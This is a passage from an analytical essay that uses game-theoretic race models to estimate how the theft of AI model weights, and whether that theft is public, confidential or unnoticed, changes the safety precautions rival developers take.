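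The size of d after a theft is uncertain. Banerjee argues in a short post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that weights alone reveal little about how to do AI research. If so, a theft would usually leave part of the gap in place, and the row for d = 0 would be an extreme case.

### A thief without the safety expertise

The figures for an unnoticed theft are also based on the assumption that the thief can take precautions as effectively as the victim. A scenario by Wasil and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. In it, an American company thinks its new model is too dangerous to develop further and plans to pause for at least a few months to work on safeguards. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with help from an insider, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. Without adequate safeguards, the state may lose control of them.

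Suppose, then, that the thief's precautions are only half as effective as the victim's, and that both teams know this. In the example with d = 0.2, an unnoticed thief still sets its safety level just under 0.55, but its AI is safe only 27.5% of the time, so the risk rises from 45% to 72.5%.

If this theft is public, the thief has less to gain from overtaking. When the victim's safety is s, winning is worth 0.5 × (s − 0.2) to the thief and losing is worth 0.2 × s. These are equal at s = 0.33, so the victim can take slightly more care than against a competent thief, and the risk is 67%. Publicity now lowers the risk a little, but at d = 0 publicity still raises the risk from 62.5% to 100%.

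The company in the scenario was taking every precaution it could, which in the model means that D was at least e, so e replaces D in the formulas. With e = 0.8, equally competent teams and a remaining gap of 0.2, the risk is zero before the theft, 20% if nobody notices it and 75% if it is public. Wasil and colleagues concentrate on what the thief would do. They don't discuss whether the company would end its pause when it learned of the theft, although in the model ending the pause accounts for most of the danger.

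### Who gains from publicity

The victim's interests differ from everyone else's. If the theft goes unnoticed, the thief wins safely with probability D/e − d, and the victim gets 1 − e in that case, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)(D/e − d). If the theft is public, the victim wins and expects d/e. In the example, publicity gives the victim a higher payoff whenever d is above about 0.10:

| Gap left after the theft, d | Victim's payoff if unnoticed | Victim's payoff if public |
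|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

When d is between 0.10 and 0.33, revealing the theft helps the victim but raises the total risk. At d = 0.2, the victim's payoff more than doubles, because a 25% chance of winning safely is worth more to it than a 55% chance of its enemy winning safely. The thief is worse off, since its payoff drops from 0.55 to 0.05. So are any third parties, who would have preferred the safer race regardless of who won.

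A victim that doesn't know about the theft can't decide whether to reveal it. That decision would fall to someone else who had found out, such as a friendly intelligence service or a newspaper. A government that cared mainly about its own side winning would want the theft revealed in some cases where a neutral observer would not.

In this model, the thief always prefers to keep the theft secret, because d is smaller than D. This isn't obvious, since a state might want to boast that it had caught up.

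### When the victim finds out in confidence

Suppose the victim discovers the theft and the thief doesn't know it has been discovered. The thief sets its safety just under D/e − d, which puts its score just above the one it expects from the victim. The victim can win by lowering its safety slightly below D/e. The risk stays at about 1 − D/e, or 25% in the example, whatever the value of d. The victim's payoff is about 0.75, as it was before the theft.

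In this model, confidential discovery of any theft is therefore safer than public knowledge of it, and at least as safe as no discovery. The victim doesn't need to give up much safety because the thief has misjudged the safety level the victim will choose. If the thief leaves a margin for error, the victim has to cut safety further, to just under 0.65 for a margin of 0.1.

The thief might have a source inside the victim's company who secretly reports that the theft has been discovered. The thief then lowers its safety a little further and wins, and the risk at d = 0.2 goes back to about 45%. If the victim secretly learns about the source, it can win again at a risk of about 25%. Each additional secret changes the winner but hardly affects how careful either team is, because one of them is always confident and mistaken. Safety falls to d/e only when neither team can still be fooled. In this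 model, most of the damage occurs only once the theft is common knowledge, which requires more than both teams knowing about it.

### When the thief begins to suspect

A real thief is seldom sure whether the victim has found out. Suppose the thief assigns probability q to the victim knowing about the theft, and an informed victim knows q. If the thief always aimed just above the victim's old score, an informed victim would always beat it. The thief therefore sometimes cuts safety further, and so does the informed victim. In equilibrium, both choose unpredictably from a range of safety levels.

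We can work out the range from the thief's choice. Let v be the victim's safety level that the thief just beats, so the thief's level is v − d, and let H be the thief's probability of winning.

- If the thief raises v by a tiny amount ε, it is safer in every case where it wins, which gains it ε × H.
- But it now loses to informed victims whose safety levels lie in between. Each of these cases costs it (v − d) − (1 − e)v, or ev − d.

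The thief is indifferent across the range only if these balance everywhere, which requires H to fall in proportion to (ev − d)^(−1/e). At the top of the range, v = D/e, the thief beats only an uninformed victim, so H is 1 − q. At the bottom it always wins, so H is 1. Solving for the bottom gives

v = (d + (D − d)(1 − q)^e)/e.

An informed victim that chooses this lowest level is certain to win, so the level is also its expected payoff. For e = 0.8, D = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the formula gives these values:

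| Thief's suspicion q | Informed victim's lowest safety level and expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

As suspicion grows, the effect of a confidential discovery thus gradually approaches that of a public one. A little suspicion adds little risk. At 50% suspicion, the average risk with an informed victim is about 42%, up from 25%. That is close to the 45% risk of an unnoticed theft but still well below the 75% risk of a public one.

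Keeping suspicion low could be hard, because the obvious responses to a theft are visible. To prevent theft, Wasil and colleagues suggest locking down the data centre that holds the weights and talking to the suspected attacker, and a company that had just discovered a theft would probably want to do the same. An insider who had helped the thief might notice that colleagues had lost access. A diplomatic protest would reveal the discovery to the thief directly. *The Manhattan Trap* lists other things a foreign state could watch, including energy use, supply chains and what researchers are doing, so a sudden change of pace might also give the discovery away.

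### Telling a government and telling the public

A company that finds a theft can report it confidentially or announce it, and the choice can make a large difference in these calculations. Most proposals for confidential reporting cover models' capabilities rather than thefts. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommends that developers tell government AI safety institutes about early signs of dangerous capabilities before they deploy a model. The institutes would protect the information, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with foreign institutes only if those could keep it secure. The proposal builds on leading developers' earlier promise, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to share with trusted bodies what they can't share publicly.

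The same arrangement could carry reports of stolen weights, as could channels that Wasil and colleagues propose, such as regular government interviews with company employees, hotlines staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and auditors who work inside the companies. Without alerting the thief, a government might then help the victim estimate how much the thief had gained and protect the next model.

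A confidential report is more likely to leak if more people receive it. In the example with d = 0.2, suppose that a leak would take the thief by surprise and that a report that doesn't leak causes no suspicion. The risk is 25% without a leak and 75% with one, so reporting is safer than leaving the theft undiscovered if the chance of a leak is below 40%. At d = 0.4, confidential reporting is safer even if the report is certain to leak. At d = 0, it can only do harm, since an unnoticed theft is no riskier than the original race.

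That last result is a poor argument for keeping a theft secret from the company that was robbed. It depends on the thief being competent, and a company that doesn't know about a theft can't stop the next one. Democratic oversight is another reason for disclosure. Khanna, the congressman who asked AI companies about attempts to get at their weights, could hardly judge whether their security was adequate without an answer. But lawmakers can receive such answers in private, and judging by the models, it matters whether the answers are private or public.

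*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out a related conflict. A race rewards secrecy because competitors can copy ideas, but the public needs openness to hold developers to account and to debate what they should build. The point is about AI development in general, not about announcing thefts, but the conflict would be especially sharp after a theft, when the victim has the most to hide and the public has good reason to ask questions.

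### When luck affects the race

The 100% risk at a public tie comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two tied teams keep some of their precautions. The next table uses the earlier values, e = 0.8 and D = 0.6, with a decisiveness of m = 5, which gives a risk of 27% before the theft. If the theft is unnoticed, the victim keeps its old safety level of 0.84 and the thief chooses its best reply. If the theft is confidential, the victim then chooses its best reply to the thief.

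| Gap left after the theft, d | Unnoticed | Confidential | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 34% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 33% | 39% |

Public knowledge of a tie is only half as dangerous with luck as without it, but publicity now raises the risk in all three rows. Without luck, publicity lowered the risk at d = 0.4 because an unnoticed thief had to take great risks to be sure of winning. With luck, the thief accepts a 41% chance of winning and keeps its safety level at 0.51, so an unnoticed theft does less harm.

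Confidential discovery is also no longer the safest case. The victim can't guarantee a win with a tiny cut in safety, so it makes a substantial one to improve its chances. At d = 0, its safety falls from 0.84 to 0.64. Confidential discovery still does less harm than a public announcement, because both teams respond to an announcement.

If luck matters more, publicity may do no harm. At m = 2, the risk is about 3% before the theft, and a theft that erases the gap reduces it to zero. Both teams then take every precaution, whether or not the victim knows about the theft.

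### When the rivals can wait or pause

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a reckless laggard can become careful once it has caught up. In the earlier example with e = 0.9, the risk was 44% while one state was behind and 7% when both were level. A theft could lower the risk in the same way if it gives the laggard the leader's understanding as well as its technology.

This improvement happens even if the victim doesn't know about the theft. The victim was already deploying the older, safer version, and the thief's best reply is to do the same. Revealing the theft adds a danger here, because two states that know they are level might each expect the other to deploy the newest version, and the risk in that equilibrium is 43%. A victim that doesn't know about the theft has no reason to expect its rival to deploy the newest version, so secrecy avoids this danger.

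The opposite can happen when rivals are able to pace. In the earlier calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the safety threshold, a leader at the threshold waits for a laggard only if the gap is below about 0.29. If the gap is 0.5, the leader races. A laggard that catches up through theft is ready to pace, but the leader doesn't know that the gap has closed and keeps racing. If the theft becomes public, both can pace and avoid the risk completely.

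A thief in this position would gain from admitting the theft. In that example, pacing from a tie is worth 0.400 to it, compared with 0.345 for racing. In the original race model, the thief had a strong incentive to hide the theft.

The table compares the four models' results for a theft that closes the gap completely. The values of e and the starting gaps differ between models, so the rows are comparable only in the direction of change.

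| Model | Before the theft | Unnoticed | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score always wins | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| With luck, m = 5 | 27% | 24% | 50% |
| Laggard can wait | 44% | 7% | 7% or 43% |
| Rivals can pace (constant hazard of 0.9, risk within one unit of time) | 59% | 59% | 0% or 59% |

In the last two rows, the effect of publicity depends on what each side expects the other to do next. A theft is likely to worsen those expectations. In Fudenberg and Koh's version where stopping is permanent and news arrives two years late, a team with 20% trust in its rival gains by stopping first. If discovering a theft cut trust on both sides to 8%, every equilibrium would be a race that ended in disaster.

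Trust among competitors was low even without a confirmed theft. Fudenberg and Koh recall that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh also leave out one danger of theft, because in them a second copy of the most advanced system does not add to the hazard. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the copy causes the catastrophe while the original is not in use. Two teams that agreed to pace their development after a theft would still have twice as many places where an accident could start.

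### False and exaggerated reports

A report of a theft can raise the risk even if nothing was stolen. Suppose the real gap is still 0.6, but everyone sees the leader accept a report that it has shrunk to 0.2. In the original model with e = 0.8, the leader lowers its safety from 0.75 to 0.25. The laggard is too far behind to profit from this, so the leader still wins, but the risk rises from 25% to 75%. A false report of a tie raises the risk to 100%. When the model includes luck and m = 5, a false report of a tie raises the risk from 27% to about 52%.

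So a false report can be as harmful as a true one, and in this model it leaves both sides worse off. The accused laggard's payoff drops from 0.15 to 0.05 because the winner is now more reckless. The laggard would like to prove its innocence, but a denial isn't credible, since a real thief would gain even more from being believed. It would have to offer evidence that a thief couldn't, perhaps by letting inspectors see how it built its models, which most states would be reluctant to do.

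Exaggerating a theft also raises the risk. If a theft leaves a gap of 0.4 but commentators persuade the victim that its lead is gone, the risk is 100%, when an accurate report would have meant 50%. Understating the theft lowers the risk. If the teams are level but the victim believes it is still 0.4 ahead, the thief wins with a safety level just under 0.5, and the risk is 50% rather than the 100% it would be if the victim knew the truth.

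Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Stafford and colleagues, make the general point that a team that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere perception that a rival is nearing a breakthrough could destabilize international relations, since states would act on rumours. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* says that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians judge uncertainty differently even within one government, and that what one side means as sensible hedging may look like aggression to the other.

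These arguments are plausible, but no measurements support them yet. They do suggest that anyone who discovers an intrusion should estimate what the thief took, and how much the thief can do with it, before making a public statement about the lead. If a company says only that attackers "accessed model weights", the press has to guess the value of d and may well guess zero.

### Other rivals who hear the news

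When news breaks that one state has stolen a company's weights, other states learn that the company's defences can be beaten, and some may try to steal the weights too. If the public theft leaves the thief 0.2 behind the victim, and a third team then uses the same weakness to get within 0.1, the third team becomes the runner-up. In the original model, the victim's safety then falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

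When the race involves luck, extra rivals reduce safety even if all the teams are level. Extending the condition for two level teams to n level teams gives each a safety level of n/((n − 1)me). With m = 5 and e = 0.8, two level teams each take half of the possible precautions, while three each take 37.5%, so the risk rises from 50% to 62.5%.

Some rivals may instead give up when they learn that two teams are now at the front, as laggards do in the innovation races where a leader reveals its progress. Others may ask one of the two for access. None of the models includes alliances, so they don't help predict which reaction would be more common.

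Wasil and colleagues note that once weights have spread, a government can't recall them and may need an agreement among everyone who has a copy. Each additional thief makes such an agreement harder to reach. This is a reason to warn other companies quickly and privately about how an attack worked, since new attackers might also learn from a public description.

### Responses other than cutting safety

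In the race models, a victim that loses its lead can respond only by taking less care, but a real victim has other options, some of which are better for everyone.

The victim's most obvious response is to protect its next model. Suppose that a public theft has left a gap of 0.2, so that the victim's safety would be 0.25. Suppose also that the next model adds 0.3 to the victim's capability, and that tighter security keeps the thief from copying it but slows research, which reduces that gain by 0.05. The gap then grows to 0.45, the victim's safety rises to 0.56 and the risk falls from 75% to 44%. This takes time, and it works only if the victim waits for the new gap before deciding how careful to be.

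A theft discovered near the end of a race may leave the victim no time to respond. In role-playing games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players often neglected security for most of the game and learned only in the last turns that someone had stolen their model weights or secret methods. The researchers observe that no cyberattack has yet caused a shock like that of Sputnik. They think that if such a shock came too late in an AI race, the victim would be unlikely to get another chance to catch up.

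They also name stolen weights or secrets as one of the most likely causes of a conventional or even nuclear war late in such a race. The games are weak evidence for that, but other work gives the mechanism some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a weaker state's weapons programme. In the model, the best predictor of a preventive attack is how soon the strong state thinks the programme will finish, not whether it exists. Learning of a theft could suddenly shorten that estimate by months.

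Sabotage is a less drastic possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a proposal that states should deter each other from racing by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. They see some merit in it but warn that it works only if all sides understand the threat the same way, and that states might turn to missiles if cyberattacks stopped working. A theft would make the thief's threat more credible, because a state that can copy a model from a data centre can perhaps also damage it.

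The victim might also release a model earlier than planned. Banerjee expects a thief to make little money by selling access to a stolen model, partly because the victim could respond by releasing its best model and running it more cheaply. That would protect the victim's business, but it would reduce safety if the company had been holding the model back for further tests.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, to illustrate race pressure after a theft. In the scenario, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power, which sets off a sprint to copy and scale up the system. The scenario also shows the thief changing its plans. Because its writers chose what everyone in it would do, it can't show that a sprint is the most likely outcome.

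### Does the threat of theft weaken the case for racing?

Some writers see a hopeful side to poor security, because there is less point in sacrificing safety to build a lead that a rival can steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this as one of several arguments against racing. They doubt that companies can soon secure their models against a determined state. If the thief was skilled enough to use and improve what it took, they argue, a winner would struggle to get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

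Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with a table of payoffs for two states. A state that races alone originally got 4, but the difficulty of keeping a lead reduces this to 3, which is also what each state gets if both hold back. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. From these payoffs, they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

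This is true only in the strict sense, because with these numbers racing is as good as restraint if the other state holds back, and better if it doesn't. A state that has any doubt about its rival should therefore still race, so the threat of theft alone doesn't get the two states out of the race. The paper warns readers not to attach much weight to the exact numbers, and it relies on diplomacy and deterrence to change what rivals do.

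The EA Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that winning is worth less if a loser can easily steal the winner's weights, so better security might encourage racing by making victory more valuable. The post presents this as a possible side effect, without claiming that it is likely or that better security is bad on balance.

The race model can give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Let enmity e = 0.8, so that a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. Suppose that half the time the loser steals the finished AI and the two share the advantage, getting 0.6 each. On average, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser 0.4. The loser gets half as much as the winner, as if enmity were 0.5. A public gap of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

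But weak security also makes it easier to steal weights before the race is over, which shrinks the gap. With good security, the original lead of 0.6 supports a safety level of 0.75. With weak security and an enmity of 0.5, the remaining gap would have to be at least 0.375 to support the same level, so the thief could take no more than about three-eighths of the lead. In this example, better security makes the race safer unless thefts tend to be small.

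Discovering a theft also matters less if the teams expected it. If both teams had assumed from the start that the laggard would copy the victim's weights, they would have treated the gap as d. The risk would already have been 1 − d/e, and news of the theft would not raise it. Companies that openly admit they can't keep out a capable state partly expect such a theft. The shock would be greatest for a victim that had relied on its lead and believed its weights were safe.
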